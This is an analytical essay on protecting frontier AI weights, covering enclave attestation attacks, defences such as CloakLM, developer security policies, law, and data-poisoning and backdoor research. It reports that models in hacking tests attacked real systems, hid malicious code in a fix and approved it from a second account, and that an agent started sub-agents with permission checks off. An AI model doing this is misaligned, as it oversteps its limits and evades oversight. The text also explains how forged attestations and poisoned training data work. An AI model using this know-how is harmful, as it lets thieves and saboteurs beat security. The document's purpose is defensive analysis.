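The manufacturers have mostly declined to treat the attacks as flaws. Intel (2025) said that physical attacks like TEE.fail remain out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for planning no fix. Intel also told Chuang and colleagues that no update could change the encryption in its current processors. Cybersecurity Help's *TEE.Fail attack exposes secrets in Intel and AMD secure enclaves* reported that Nvidia had known about the attack since June 2025 and was preparing a statement.

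The manufacturers' position has some merit, since a person has to install the device inside the server, and *TEE Anchor* notes that this is harder in a closely guarded data centre. But KU Leuven describes the technology as designed to shield data even from the cloud provider, and the provider's own technicians can open the server. RAND's conditions for using confidential computing at SL4 and SL5 include protection against physical attack. By the manufacturers' own account, their current server processors don't offer this protection, at least against a device on the memory bus.

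### What happens when a signing key leaks

Chuang and colleagues used their device to recover an Intel processor's attestation key. They did not steal a language model, but the key may be just as useful to someone who wants the weights.

The key management system receives a document, a signature and a certificate, and checks that the signature matches the document. It does not inspect the server itself. Anyone who has the private key can produce a matching signature for any document, so the thief writes a document containing the measurement that the developer expects and the thief's own public key, then signs it. Because the signature is valid, the system sends the decryption key to an ordinary computer with no enclave. The thief still needs the encrypted weights, but the design allows the developer to keep those under weaker protection.

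Researchers have defeated attestation in demonstrations. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* reports that the WireTap team used a forged attestation to join a blockchain's test network and received the secret that its members share. With TEE.fail, Chuang and colleagues presented another computer's Nvidia attestation as their own and ran GPU work without any protection. The Intel machine whose key they extracted had the latest security updates, so requiring up-to-date software would not have stopped them.

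A thief also does not have to enter the developer's data centre if the developer accepts any genuine Intel processor. They can buy a server, extract its key at home and request the weights from there. Some users of enclaves have responded by accepting only processors on an approved list, or only those proven to be in a secure location. This suits a frontier developer, which knows which machines it rents. It still fails if somebody extracted the key from a listed server before delivery, because the key remains valid afterwards.

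Software alone can sometimes extract such a secret. AMD's processors derive their signing keys from a root secret s, and AMD wanted to make sure that old, vulnerable software on the chip could not pose as a newer version. In simplified form, version v receives a seed made by applying a hash function H to s repeatedly:

seed for version v = H applied 255 − v times to s.

Version 10 gets the result of 245 hashes. To pose as version 11, it would need the result of 244, and nobody can feasibly run a hash backwards. But anyone who has s can calculate the seed for every version. In *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, Shen and Qin (2026) recovered s from AMD's Milan processors, the first generation with this scheme. They did so after taking control of the server's software and did not need to open the machine.

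AMD replied that it saw no need for action because the attack depends on an older flaw it had already disclosed. This is not very reassuring, since the older flaw is in code that AMD can't change after manufacture. A developer's best protection may be not to send weights to that generation of chips. Intel has faced a software attack too. Its *TDXRay* (2026) acknowledges research in which a malicious cloud host inferred secrets from an enclave's use of shared parts of the processor, and says programmers can prevent this by following Intel's guidelines.

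Pattern Labs and Anthropic listed forged attestations among the risks in June 2025, four months before TEE.fail became public. To deal with such flaws, they recommended monitoring vulnerability reports, installing updates promptly and, for the most dangerous models, employing experts to search for unknown flaws. Updates do little against a weakness in the hardware's encryption, so operators have to rely on locks and guards to prevent such attacks until new processors arrive.

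### Sending weights to a customer's machines

Some customers want a frontier model on machines they control, for example because a government requires its data to stay in the country. The developer then controls neither the computer nor the building it is in. In September 2026 OPAQUE, which sells confidential computing, released an open standard for this case, the Weight Custody Manifest (WCM). Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* quotes OPAQUE's chief platform officer as saying that "WCM protects the model from the customer."

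The exchange follows the Pattern Labs and Anthropic design. The customer's machine asks a key broker for a challenge, which is a single-use value. The attestation has to include this challenge, so an old attestation won't work. The broker checks that the signatures are valid, that the manufacturer hasn't withdrawn any certificates, and that the machine meets the conditions the developer signed. It sends the key only if all these checks pass. The developer can withdraw access later, but that can't bring back weights that someone has already extracted.

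The software passes all 91 tests that OPAQUE has published. The tests use invented certificates to check that the broker follows its own rules. They do not verify a GPU's cryptographic evidence, and the public demonstration runs both sides of the exchange in one ordinary program with a placeholder key. OPAQUE says it also ran the exchange on an Nvidia H100 and on AMD and Intel servers at Microsoft and Google. That would be better evidence, but it is the vendor's own account. A developer that wants to rely on the standard has to repeat the test on the machines that will hold its model.

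Help Net Security points out that the standard cannot detect an extracted signing key, and OPAQUE refers its users to the research on physical attacks without claiming to have solved the problem. These weaknesses matter more here than in a guarded cloud data centre, because the possible thief owns the server and can spend as long as they like attacking it. The standard would probably stop a customer from casually copying the file, and it would give the developer evidence of which machines received the key. If a foreign state badly wants a model, sending it to a building that state controls would be unwise.

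### Scattering the weights in GPU memory

CloakLM, which Jain and colleagues introduced in June 2026, is meant to stop a thief who gets hold of the contents of GPU memory or intercepts them as they pass between the processor and the GPU. The attack could come from another customer's machine, a GPU on the same fast network, or a person with a recording device. The usual software stores each layer of a model in one long stretch of memory, in order, so the raw contents are enough for a thief to work out where each layer starts.

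CloakLM breaks up the order of a model's layers in memory by loading them in a random sequence and scattering each one over separate two-megabyte pages. The GPU keeps a private table of where everything is, so the model still runs and gives the same answers. CloakLM also fills the connection to the GPU with harmless traffic, which leaves less room for stolen data.

Jain and colleagues tested CloakLM with three open models of up to 30 billion parameters. They copied GPU memory using a known attack and tried different arrangements of the pieces until the model gave a correct answer. They could rebuild up to 11 gigabytes of a model in about eight hours without CloakLM, but not even 64 megabytes in the same time with it. The extra traffic raised the time needed to copy 48 gigabytes from 45 seconds to more than eight minutes.

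Answers took no measurable extra time when the pages moved only about once every 1,000 steps of the model. Starting a model took about 1.1 seconds longer per gigabyte, plus roughly 1.5 seconds for each GPU.

The 64-megabyte result is weaker than it looks. That much memory is 32 pages, which have about 2.6 × 10³⁵ possible orders. Nobody could try them all, but a thief may be able to narrow them down, because every number in the model is still in plain form and pages from the same layer may share statistical features. A thief who has the pages can also work on them for months. An eight-hour test can't show whether CloakLM meets the standard Jain and colleagues set for it, which is that rebuilding a stolen model must take more effort than training an equivalent one.

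Their test against Hermes was also indirect, because they had no recording hardware and simulated the traffic from a log. Shuffling reduced the accuracy of a copied two-way classifier from about 0.9 to about 0.5, which is no better than guessing, but the results might differ for traffic actually recorded from a large model.

CloakLM assumes that the server's operating system, its drivers and the software that divides it between customers are secure. An intruder who controls any of these could read the table and put the pages back in order. Confidential computing starts from nearly the opposite assumption, that this software may be hostile. Jain and colleagues therefore present CloakLM as an addition to enclaves, and claim only that it makes theft harder. Someone who probes the memory of a protected GPU would find scattered pages instead of an orderly model.

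### Computing without decrypting

Homomorphic encryption would avoid the weak point, because the server would compute on the encrypted weights without decrypting them. A toy scheme shows how this is possible. It encrypts a number by cubing it and keeping the remainder after dividing by 33, which turns 2 into 8 and 4 into 31. A server that sees only 8 and 31 can multiply them to get 248, which leaves a remainder of 17. Encrypting the product of 2 and 4 also gives 17, so the server has worked out the encrypted answer without learning either number.

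Anyone could break a code this small, and it handles only multiplication. A language model also needs addition and other operations, in enormous numbers for every token. Pattern Labs and Anthropic conclude that such methods aren't yet mature enough for the scale and speed of AI inference, but they give no figures. For confidential computing, Jain and colleagues cite earlier measurements of about 10 to 20 per cent extra delay, so a two-second answer would take up to 2.4 seconds. They believe even this delay is enough to keep most inference outside enclaves.

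Homomorphic encryption would be a much stronger protection if it were fast enough. A device on the memory bus would record only encrypted numbers, and a forged attestation would not help a thief, because no server would receive the key. The developer would still have to guard the key on the machine that decrypts the answers.

| Attacker | Confidential computing | CloakLM | Homomorphic encryption, if it were practical |
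|---|---|---|---|
| Hacker who controls the server's operating system | Stops, unless the chip or the enclave program has a flaw | Does not stop | Stops |
| Another customer who reads GPU memory | Stops within the protected group of chips | Makes rebuilding the model harder | Stops |
| Technician with a device on the memory bus | Does not reliably stop on current Intel and AMD servers | Does not cover main memory; hinders recording of traffic to the GPU | Stops |
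| Customer who distils the model from its answers | Does not stop | Does not stop | Does not stop |

Confidential computing is the most useful of these methods for a developer who rents machines in well-guarded buildings, because it protects the weights even after an intruder has taken over the server, and most intruders get in over the network. It also works well alongside a limit on outgoing data.

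Jain and colleagues write that the security of model weights in accelerator memory "remains largely unaddressed". That is fair for GPUs, which hold a running model's weights, but not for protected processors in general. Shen and Qin's review of earlier work covers more than a dozen attacks on AMD's enclaves alone. Researchers have studied GPUs much less, and Jain and colleagues had only two attacks on weights in GPU memory, Hermes and the memory-copying method, to test their defence against.

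## How well do the leading developers protect their weights in 2026?

Anthropic designs its main protections to stop criminals, activists and corporate spies. It does not claim that they would stop an intelligence agency or an employee who already works with the weights. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (rud.is, 2026), a security blogger's summary of the company's latest risk report, Anthropic believes that no frontier developer can yet stop such attackers. Anthropic can't inspect its rivals' networks, but its claim is consistent with RAND's 2024 finding that companies could not yet buy everything they needed for SL4.

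### Whom ASL-3 is meant to stop

Anthropic's security rules come from its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023. Anthropic later explained that the policy worked by "if-then" commitments. If a model became capable enough to be dangerous in some way, the company had to introduce stricter safeguards, including some against theft. It called each set of safeguards an AI Safety Level (ASL).

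Anthropic activated ASL-3 in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. The level is for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic activated it as a precaution, because it thought its next models were increasingly likely to reach that threshold. Its smaller models don't all get the same protection; in February 2026, for instance, Claude Haiku 4.5 did not require ASL-3.

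The appendices to the risk report that Anthropic published that month set out which attackers ASL-3 covers.

| Attacker | Does ASL-3 cover them? |
|---|---|
| Cybercriminal groups, hacktivists and corporate spies | Yes |
| Insiders with no route to systems that process the weights | Yes |
| Insiders who have access to those systems, or can request it for a limited time | No |
| State programmes that specifically target Anthropic | No |
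| About ten non-state groups with state-level resources and new zero-day attacks | No |

ASL-3 and RAND's SL3 are therefore not equivalent, despite the shared number. RAND designed SL3 to deal with insiders as well as organised crime. Anthropic excludes from ASL-3 the insiders who could do the most damage, and its definition of these "sophisticated" insiders is broad enough to include employees who have no access now but may request it.

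Until May 2025, Anthropic had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". It widened the exclusion that month, when it also activated the standard. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives the reasons. A biological weapons disaster would probably require many people to have an unguarded model, and they would be likelier to get one through a universal jailbreak (a way of talking a model out of its safeguards that works on almost any request) than through theft. Few employees could steal the model in any case. For models that speed up AI research, Anthropic's main concern was that the models themselves would sabotage its work, which they could do without anyone stealing the weights.

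The first reason is weak if the thief publishes the file. LLaMA spread within days. A developer can fix a jailbreak, but everyone who downloads a stolen model keeps an unguarded copy permanently. The small number of employees is not very reassuring either, as Nevo's calculation for 50 trusted people showed. Anthropic gives a better reason for the exclusion when it admits that stopping these attackers would take security investments "beyond what we've currently achieved".

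### Ten controls, with some details missing

The February report lists ten notable controls, several of which address stolen logins. Employees use physical security keys, and only devices that Anthropic manages and has approved can log in to systems containing weights. Users of privileged accounts must log in again every hour. Even if an attacker steals a valid login token, the system should reject sensitive operations from an unapproved network location.

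Other controls limit what an intruder can do after getting in. A second employee must approve access to the weights, and employees' computers run only approved software. Separate network zones make it harder to move from a less sensitive system to a more sensitive one. Anthropic also limits outgoing data, prevents its cloud accounts from writing weights to storage outside the protected area, and collects security logs in one place so software can check them for unusual activity.

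These are sensible defences against the stolen password in the earlier example. They would also hinder an employee acting alone, even though Anthropic doesn't promise that ASL-3 will stop an employee who has access. But outsiders can't judge how completely Anthropic applies them. rud.is found that Anthropic had redacted caveats on six of the ten controls from the public version of the August report, without identifying which six. A caveat might describe a minor exception for old equipment or a way around the whole control.

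In a more detailed, non-binding plan from October 2024, Anthropic said it intended to plant fake model weights as decoys, search its offices for listening devices and give researchers tools that did not expose the weights directly. RAND recommends similar measures. None of the three planned measures is on the 2026 list, but Anthropic has not necessarily abandoned them, since the list includes only notable controls and a company may prefer not to disclose its decoys.

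### What changed in February 2026

Under its original policy, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI. The company rewrote the policy in February 2026 and has since revised it four times, most recently in July.

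The new version separates Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic plans to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections. Its industry recommendations are more demanding, and would probably require "security roughly in line with RAND SL4" for models that could replace scarce experts in developing new chemical or biological weapons and for models that could automate the work of large research teams. Anthropic says it can't commit to following these recommendations unilaterally. It argues that if a careful developer stopped while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

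This argument is stronger for some dangers than for others. If a rival releases an equally dangerous model without safeguards, protecting Anthropic's copy does little for the public. But if Anthropic's model is the most capable in the world, a state that steals it gains capabilities that no rival's model could have provided. The policy partly allows for this. If Anthropic has clear evidence that it alone has or will soon have a model that can automate AI research, it promises to delay development as needed until it can make a strong case that the risk is contained. Something like SL4 could then become a condition for going ahead. The promise lapses when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.

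Anthropic would also make that judgement itself. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi objected that the company promises to make a good argument and then decides whether the argument is good. The older policy also left a lot to the company's judgement, but readers could more easily check whether Anthropic had paused than whether an argument was strong.

In May 2026, Anthropic also raised the threshold for stronger protection. For new kinds of chemical and biological weapons, the threshold used to cover models that could "significantly help" the people trying to make them. It now covers models that can "functionally substitute" for scarce experts. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the August report acknowledged that Anthropic's models may significantly help such people but concluded that they do not meet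 the new threshold. The change has a limited effect on the protection of the weights, because even above the threshold Anthropic plans only to extend protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more uses. However, it means that the recommendation of SL4 does not yet apply.

The recommendation makes an unusual exception for developers that submit to a credible industry-wide safety regime, who would not have to treat one another as threats to their weights. The security that Anthropic considers necessary therefore depends partly on politics. If a treaty covered the most capable states, developers would no longer have to defend against the most capable thieves.

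### Goals with dates

Anthropic now puts its plans for better security in a separate Frontier Safety Roadmap, which it describes as a set of public goals rather than hard commitments. The broadest goal is to complete "a strong majority" of a list of security improvements by 1 July 2027. In October 2026, Anthropic added the physical security of data centres to this goal because it is building more of its own.

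According to the same roadmap, Anthropic's models could plausibly automate the work of large research teams as soon as early 2027. If they do, the deadline for the improvements could fall several months after the company has a model for which it recommends SL4. Anthropic expects to have achieved most of its goals by early 2027, so it may finish the improvements early, but the published deadline does not require it to.

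In one of the roadmap's two "moonshot" projects, Anthropic tested extreme security on a small scale, including networks with no general outside connection, to see how much it would slow people down. Anthropic's *Previous goals*, an archive of earlier versions, shows that the company postponed the first phase's deadline from May to September so that staff could work on more ordinary improvements. In May it doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one or two years. By October it had built prototype environments and planned to run some models in isolated environments "in the near future". It had not focused on physical security for them, so the prototype is still some way short of the draft SL5 standard's requirements for buildings.

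The other project checks that answers come from a particular set of weights. Anthropic's stated reason for it is that an intruder might alter a model, although the method resembles the recomputation that Rinberg and colleagues proposed for catching thieves. Anthropic did not select a third candidate, a study of whether confidential computing could protect a model throughout its development.

### Other developers' promises

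Google DeepMind ties its promises more closely to RAND's scale. The September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework recommends SL2 for models that could seriously help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, SL3 for models that substantially speed up AI research, and SL4 for models that can automate it. For models that could help with weapons, SL2 is less protection than ASL-3 appears to offer.

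OpenAI uses its own scale in its Preparedness Framework of April 2025. A model with "High" capability needs adequate security controls before release, and a "Critical" one also needs them during development. In its August 2025 framework, xAI aims to prevent theft by a motivated non-state attacker. Meta promised in its February 2025 framework to protect the most dangerous models from exfiltration as far as is technically feasible and commercially practicable. The last condition makes Meta's promise hard to break, because a company can nearly always argue that a costly measure was not practicable.

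OpenAI had to apply its highest level in 2026. In August, Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that OpenAI was slowing the release of its next model, Astra, because it could not rule out critical hacking abilities. Reuters reported that the company had also paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its strengthened controls. The pause is better evidence of a working policy than a published framework is, because OpenAI delayed its own work to comply.

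Delaying a release keeps a dangerous model from customers, but it can also lengthen the time a thief would be the only outsider with access to it. Axios also reported that Anthropic had a stronger internal model, called "Model 2", which it had no plans to release. The strongest standard Anthropic has described for protecting such a model's weights is still ASL-3.

### The hardening effort of 2026

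Anthropic decided in early April 2026 that its security risks were growing faster than its defences. Its new model, Mythos, was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers, and its employees were using far more autonomous agents than its access controls and monitoring were built to handle. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 31 August 2026) describes the company's response.

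The company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Some researchers left training work to help with security and safeguards, and the product teams paused most new features. Each team had to meet set criteria before returning to its old work, and most had done so by early summer. The teams reduced the number of people and automated accounts with standing access to weights or customer data. They also set the computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic by default and required internal services to prove their identity to one another.

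Blocking outgoing traffic by default is a substantial improvement for a company that relies on limits to data leaving its systems. Engineers now have to request each outside connection, whereas if traffic were allowed by default, someone would have to notice a dangerous connection and close it. But Anthropic doesn't say how far it cut the number of people with standing access. Its description would fit a cut from 500 people to 400 or from 500 to 20.

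The post also shows how recent some of this work is. Anthropic had promised strong protection against most thieves since May 2025, but a year later it was still removing standing access to the weights, a step it had proposed to the whole industry in 2023. This does not prove that Anthropic broke its promise, but it suggests a wide gap between having a control and applying it everywhere.

### Models that reached outside systems

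On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real computer systems during hacking tests. The models were running without their usual safeguards so that testers could measure their capabilities. They had been told that they had no internet access, but another company, which ran the test environment, had left it connected by mistake.

Five days later, Britain's AI Security Institute reported an incident of its own, in which it had deliberately connected the models to the internet. According to rud.is, the institute ran one challenge 122 times, and in ten of those runs a model acted against real targets. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 such actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the most serious case, a model hid malicious code in a genuine fix to an open-source program, then used a second account to approve its own change.

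None of this is evidence that anyone stole weights. A model under test normally works through an API, so the tester's machine sends it text and carries out the commands it writes, while the weights stay on the developer's servers. A model that breaks out of the test environment can therefore attack other computers on the internet, but it has no copy of its own weights. To get one, it would have to break into the developer's servers like any other intruder. Anthropic says its internal security played no part in the July incidents. This is plausible because the fault was in another party's network settings.

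The incidents are still relevant to weight security. Anthropic admitted that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment, where it needed several. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI's models had no open connection to use and escaped from a sealed environment through a previously unknown flaw. ASL-3 does not cover attackers who string new zero-days together, or insiders with access to systems that process the weights. An AI agent working on a developer's own cluster could soon resemble both. The self-approved change also suggests that an agent might get around rules that require two people to approve an action, although it would find it much harder to fake a colleague who has a physical key and an approved computer.

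Monitoring inside the company had gaps too. In a case described on rud.is, an Anthropic employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Following outdated instructions, the agent started other agents with permission checks switched off, and one of them deleted many jobs. No monitor covered these agents, and Anthropic found out only because the jobs had disappeared. Copying a file would have left a less obvious trace, though the limits on outgoing data might have caught the transfer.

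Elsewhere, Anthropic's software examined only a sample of what its agents did. For one large category of internal traffic the rate was 0.2 per cent. If an agent produced 100 records and the software sampled each independently, the chance that it examined at least one would be

1 − 0.998^100 ≈ 0.18.

Anthropic has since extended its monitoring to most other internal use of agents. It has also added a classifier that monitors hacking tests as they happen and blocks attempts to escape.

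Another incident occurred in April 2026, when contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic used a flaw in a data collection platform to obtain an API key, which gave them access to Mythos Preview for about two weeks. Anthropic says it contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it and that the contractors did not reach any weights. The API let them use the model but not copy it, though they could have collected its answers.

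### What the law requires

Company frameworks were a basis for the first laws on frontier AI, as GovAI points out. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and follow it. The framework must explain how the company secures unreleased weights against unauthorised modification or transfer by insiders or outsiders, so the law treats copying and alteration alike. It sets no minimum level of security, so a developer can comply with a modest plan if it describes the plan honestly and carries it out.

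The duty to report incidents is narrower. Under SB 53, unauthorised access to, alteration of, or exfiltration of weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury. A quiet theft by a foreign state might not qualify for years, if ever. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, largely follows California's approach but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident rather than 15 days.

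In June, Anthropic (2026) proposed a broader definition in a framework for future legislation. It would include any unauthorised exfiltration of a covered model's weights, whether or not anyone was hurt, and any "unauthorized, deliberate, malicious modification" of them. The extra conditions for modification are reasonable, because developers change weights constantly and sometimes make mistakes. But they mean a company could report a theft as soon as it discovered one, while it might have to establish an intruder's motives before reporting sabotage.

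The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but companies can sign it to help show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories must state which attackers their security is meant to stop, including insiders and outside groups that don't work for a state. They must also send a first report within five days of learning of a serious cybersecurity breach, such as the exfiltration of weights. Anthropic has signed the code. Its ASL-3 standard covers only some insiders, so whether it meets the code's requirement on insiders depends on how strictly the European Commission interprets that requirement.

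US federal work on securing models has mostly consisted of advice. The Cipher Brief's opinion piece called for CISA, the NSA and the FBI to publish and update voluntary guidelines on protecting unreleased models, much as US health authorities do for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. It also proposed a lead agency and a centre where AI companies could share information about attacks. The government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 adopted the idea of a centre. In June 2025, members of the House of Representatives had introduced the Advanced AI Security Readiness Act, a bill that would have the NSA write a playbook for protecting advanced AI from theft. The playbook could give developers some of the intelligence agencies' knowledge about attackers, but it would not oblige them to act on it.

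### Who checks

Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, and its chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy decide whether the assessment is adequate. At least 200 employees can read the full text, which means many people inside the company could dispute a false statement about security. They can report a suspected breach of the policy anonymously.

External checks are more limited. Anthropic must commission an outside review about once a year, but it covers whether the company followed its procedures, not whether they worked. A full external review of a risk report is compulsory only if the report covers a model that can automate AI research and its redactions prevent readers from judging the conclusions. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose Anthropic's directors, can also demand one. It had not done so by the time of the August report, according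 to The Next Web.

Outside reviewers can be critical when they get access. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, used non-public material to review the February report's section on automated research, and concluded that the report did not adequately support its claim of very low risk. A METR staff member also spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's system for monitoring agents and found several new weaknesses, some of which the company has fixed. These exercises show the sort of problem that an audit of weight security might find, although neither was such an audit.

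Anthropic says it has tried to align its security broadly with SOC 2 and ISO 27001, two widely used standards. Under both, auditors check that an organisation has suitable controls and follows them. A clean result is useful evidence that a company does the basics properly, but it does not show which of RAND's five classes of attacker the company could stop.

RAND's controls for SL3 would suit that purpose better, because an auditor could publish how many of them a developer meets without revealing how it meets them. RAND published the controls 11 days after Anthropic's August report, too late for Anthropic to use them in it.

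## Is sabotage now the less protected side?

By 2026 some researchers were making almost the opposite complaint to the one in the student's notes. Banerjee and Aarne argue in *AI Integrity*, a report for the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), that developers now have a detailed guide to preventing theft but nothing comparable for preventing secret changes to a model. They write that integrity "receives insufficient attention" from both government and industry.

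### The IAPS argument

Banerjee and Aarne consider the three aims of information security: confidentiality, availability and integrity. For confidentiality, RAND's 2024 report describes the threats and the defences, although developers have not yet put all of those defences in place. For availability, Banerjee and Aarne rely on the market, since outages cost a company revenue and annoy its customers, which already gives it good reason to prevent them. For integrity, a company would damage its reputation if somebody found a backdoor in its model, but nobody has done what RAND did for theft, which was to map the threats, define security levels and write concrete guidance.

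The premise about availability is persuasive for ordinary outages, because customers notice them at once and know whom to blame. Integrity failures are harder to trace. For example, a bank whose programmers use a backdoored model may never connect a later break-in to the model. The developer's own loss, L in the market-failure argument, may then be close to zero while the harm to others, H, is large.

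The premise about theft concerns guidance, and it doesn't mean that the weights are safe. Anthropic does not claim that it could stop a state from stealing them. Some guidance on integrity also existed before 2026. Anthropic called for a chain of custody in 2023, the NSA and its partners recommended archived hashes in 2024, and California's SB 53 covers unauthorised modification of weights as well as their transfer. Most of this guidance helps protect a finished file. Developers have much less advice on protecting the training that produces the file, and none of that advice matches defences to classes of attacker. The IAPS argument is right on this narrower point.

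### How both complaints can be true

The student thought that sabotage had taken up most of the research, and IAPS thinks that integrity has had too little. These views differ partly because the two use different terms. Banerjee and Aarne use "sabotage" only for making a model worse or more expensive to run, and "subversion" for planting behaviour in it. Of the two government programmes in the student's memo, TrojAI looked for planted behaviour, which is subversion by these definitions. GARD dealt mainly with altered inputs, which are neither sabotage nor subversion because they leave the model unchanged. Thousands of papers on misleading a classifier with an altered picture do little to help a developer find out whether someone has tampered with its training data.

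Banerjee and Aarne do not expect much sabotage in their narrow sense at present, but think it could become likely once AI is central to weapons development. In an earlier post, Banerjee mentions two precedents from other fields. The CIA's Operation Merlin passed flawed nuclear designs to Iran, and the Stuxnet malware damaged Iranian centrifuges while showing their operators normal readings. He suggests that we may not hear of more cases because neither victims nor attackers want to publicise them. His explanation may be right, but there is still little evidence of how often states carry out this kind of sabotage.

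Banerjee and Aarne divide subversion into three kinds. A model with a systematic political bias is the easiest to catch, because evaluators can question it repeatedly about politics, although removing the bias is harder. Basic backdoors, which need a trigger, are harder to catch. A model with a "secret loyalty" works for a particular person, company or state (the principal) and hides this from its developer and users. Banerjee and Aarne believe current models are not yet capable enough to scheme for a principal across many situations, but future ones may be.

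### How a network learns a backdoor

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, imagined a customer who pays another company to train an image classifier. The customer specifies the architecture, receives the finished weights and tests them on images that the trainer has never seen. Call an honestly trained model F, the trainer's backdoored model F′, and the lowest accuracy the customer will accept a. A dishonest trainer has to meet two conditions:

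accuracy of F′ on clean test images ≥ a, and

F′(x) ≠ F(x) for every image x that contains the trigger.

The trainer has to fit the trigger detector into the ordinary weights, because the customer would notice a simpler design in which a second network looks for the trigger and overrules the first. To do this, the trainer adds copies of some training images with the trigger in the picture and a wrong label. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the total error on all the images, and the network can do well on both the originals and the altered copies only if it learns to recognise the normal features and to ignore them when the trigger is present. The customer's test images don't contain the trigger, so the model passes.

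Gu and colleagues built a classifier that mistook a stop sign with a sticker on it for a speed limit sign. Training it to respond to triggers such as a yellow Post-it note reduced its accuracy on ordinary images by less than 1 per cent. They then retrained a model built for American signs to recognise Swedish ones, as a customer might after downloading a free model. It still performed 25 per cent worse on average when the trigger was in the picture.

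### Two hundred and fifty documents

Developers train large language models on text collected from the public web, so an attacker can try to poison a model by publishing pages that a developer might collect. Researchers used to assume that the attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the training data, such as 0.1 per cent. For a model with 13 billion parameters trained on 260 billion tokens, that would be 260 million tokens of poisoned text. The assumption implied that larger models were safer, because they were trained on more data.

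Souly, Rando and colleagues at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute tested this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (October 2025). They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each model's training data. Half of the models had about 20 tokens of training data per parameter. The other 36, which all had 600 million or 2 billion parameters, had either half or double that amount.

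Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a short tag that served as the trigger and then 400 to 900 randomly chosen tokens. A model that has learned the backdoor writes normally until the tag appears, then produces gibberish. The researchers measured this by the rise in perplexity, which is how improbable a text is. A rise of 50 was enough to make the text noticeably worse.

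One hundred documents did not reliably backdoor any of the models, while 250 backdoored models of every size and raised perplexity by more than 200. Those 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035 per cent of the standard training data for the smallest model and 0.00016 per cent for the largest. The percentage was more than 20 times smaller for the largest model, but the result was almost the same.

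A likely reason is that ordinary documents never contain the trigger, so they teach the model little about what should follow it. Souly and colleagues also note that larger models learn from fewer examples, which may offset any dilution. But in a smaller experiment, they gave a partly trained model a backdoor that made it switch from English to German, and further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor.

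The number of poisoned examples also mattered most in fine-tuning, the later training that turns a language model into an assistant. The researchers taught a Llama model with eight billion parameters to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. The attack needed about as many poisoned examples with 100,000 clean examples as with 1,000. They found the same pattern when they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's API.

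These results do not show that 250 web pages would compromise a frontier model. The largest model tested was small by current standards. The only behaviours planted during pretraining (the initial training on large amounts of text) were producing gibberish and switching language. Anthropic says that earlier researchers found it harder to plant insecure code or a way around safeguards. Souly and colleagues also did not test whether a backdoor planted in pretraining would survive the rest of a realistic training process, though other experiments have shown that some planted behaviour can survive safety training. Banerjee and Aarne read the study as suggesting that a small number of samples can poison a model of any size, which is more than the evidence supports.

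### Getting poison past a filter

Developers filter their training data, so an attacker has to publish more documents than the model needs to see. If a filter removes a proportion t of the poisoned documents, the attacker needs about

N = 250 / (1 − t)

of them. A filter that catches 99.9 per cent raises the number from 250 to 250,000, or about 420 million tokens. Banerjee and Aarne make a similar calculation, with shorter documents, for an imagined model trained on 100 trillion tokens. They point out that the poisoned text would still be less than a thousandth of one per cent of the data, and conclude that filters need extraordinary accuracy.

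That conclusion relies on the percentage, which the 2025 study found to be a poor measure of the attack. With the filter in place, the attacker needs a thousand times as many documents, and 250,000 similar pages are easier to notice than 250. However, the formula assumes that the filter is equally likely to catch every document. An attacker who knows how the filter works can write pages that pass it, which is why Banerjee and Aarne want developers to keep their filters secret.

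A state could publish that much text. Banerjee cites Russia's Pravda network, roughly 150 websites that have published millions of articles in a form suited to AI web crawlers. He found no good evidence that the articles had entered training data and changed how models behave. Anthropic adds that attackers' main difficulty was already getting any page into a training set, because someone who could guarantee the inclusion of one page could make it longer.

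The two reported cases of poisoned commercial models both involve Pliny the Liberator, a hacker who publishes ways around models' safeguards. Banerjee writes that xAI trained Grok 4 on posts from the social network X, where Pliny's prompts were so common that typing an exclamation mark and the name "Pliny" switched off the model's safeguards. He does not think this was deliberate. The IAPS report describes a deliberate case, in which Pliny placed text in public code repositories and DeepSeek's R1 model learned a backdoor from it. Its source is an account that Pliny helped write, so independent confirmation would be useful. If both accounts are right, they are better evidence of a practical danger than the gibberish experiments, because the models were in public use and the backdoors removed their safeguards.

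### How new is the danger?

Model size may partly explain the two complaints. The newer worry is an undetected change to a frontier model during its development, whereas the models in *BadNets* and most of those in TrojAI were small. The older research's focus on altered inputs and visible triggers explains less, because *BadNets* was already about an undetected change during development. Its trigger, a Post-it note, was visible on the road, but the customer had no way of knowing which object to look for.

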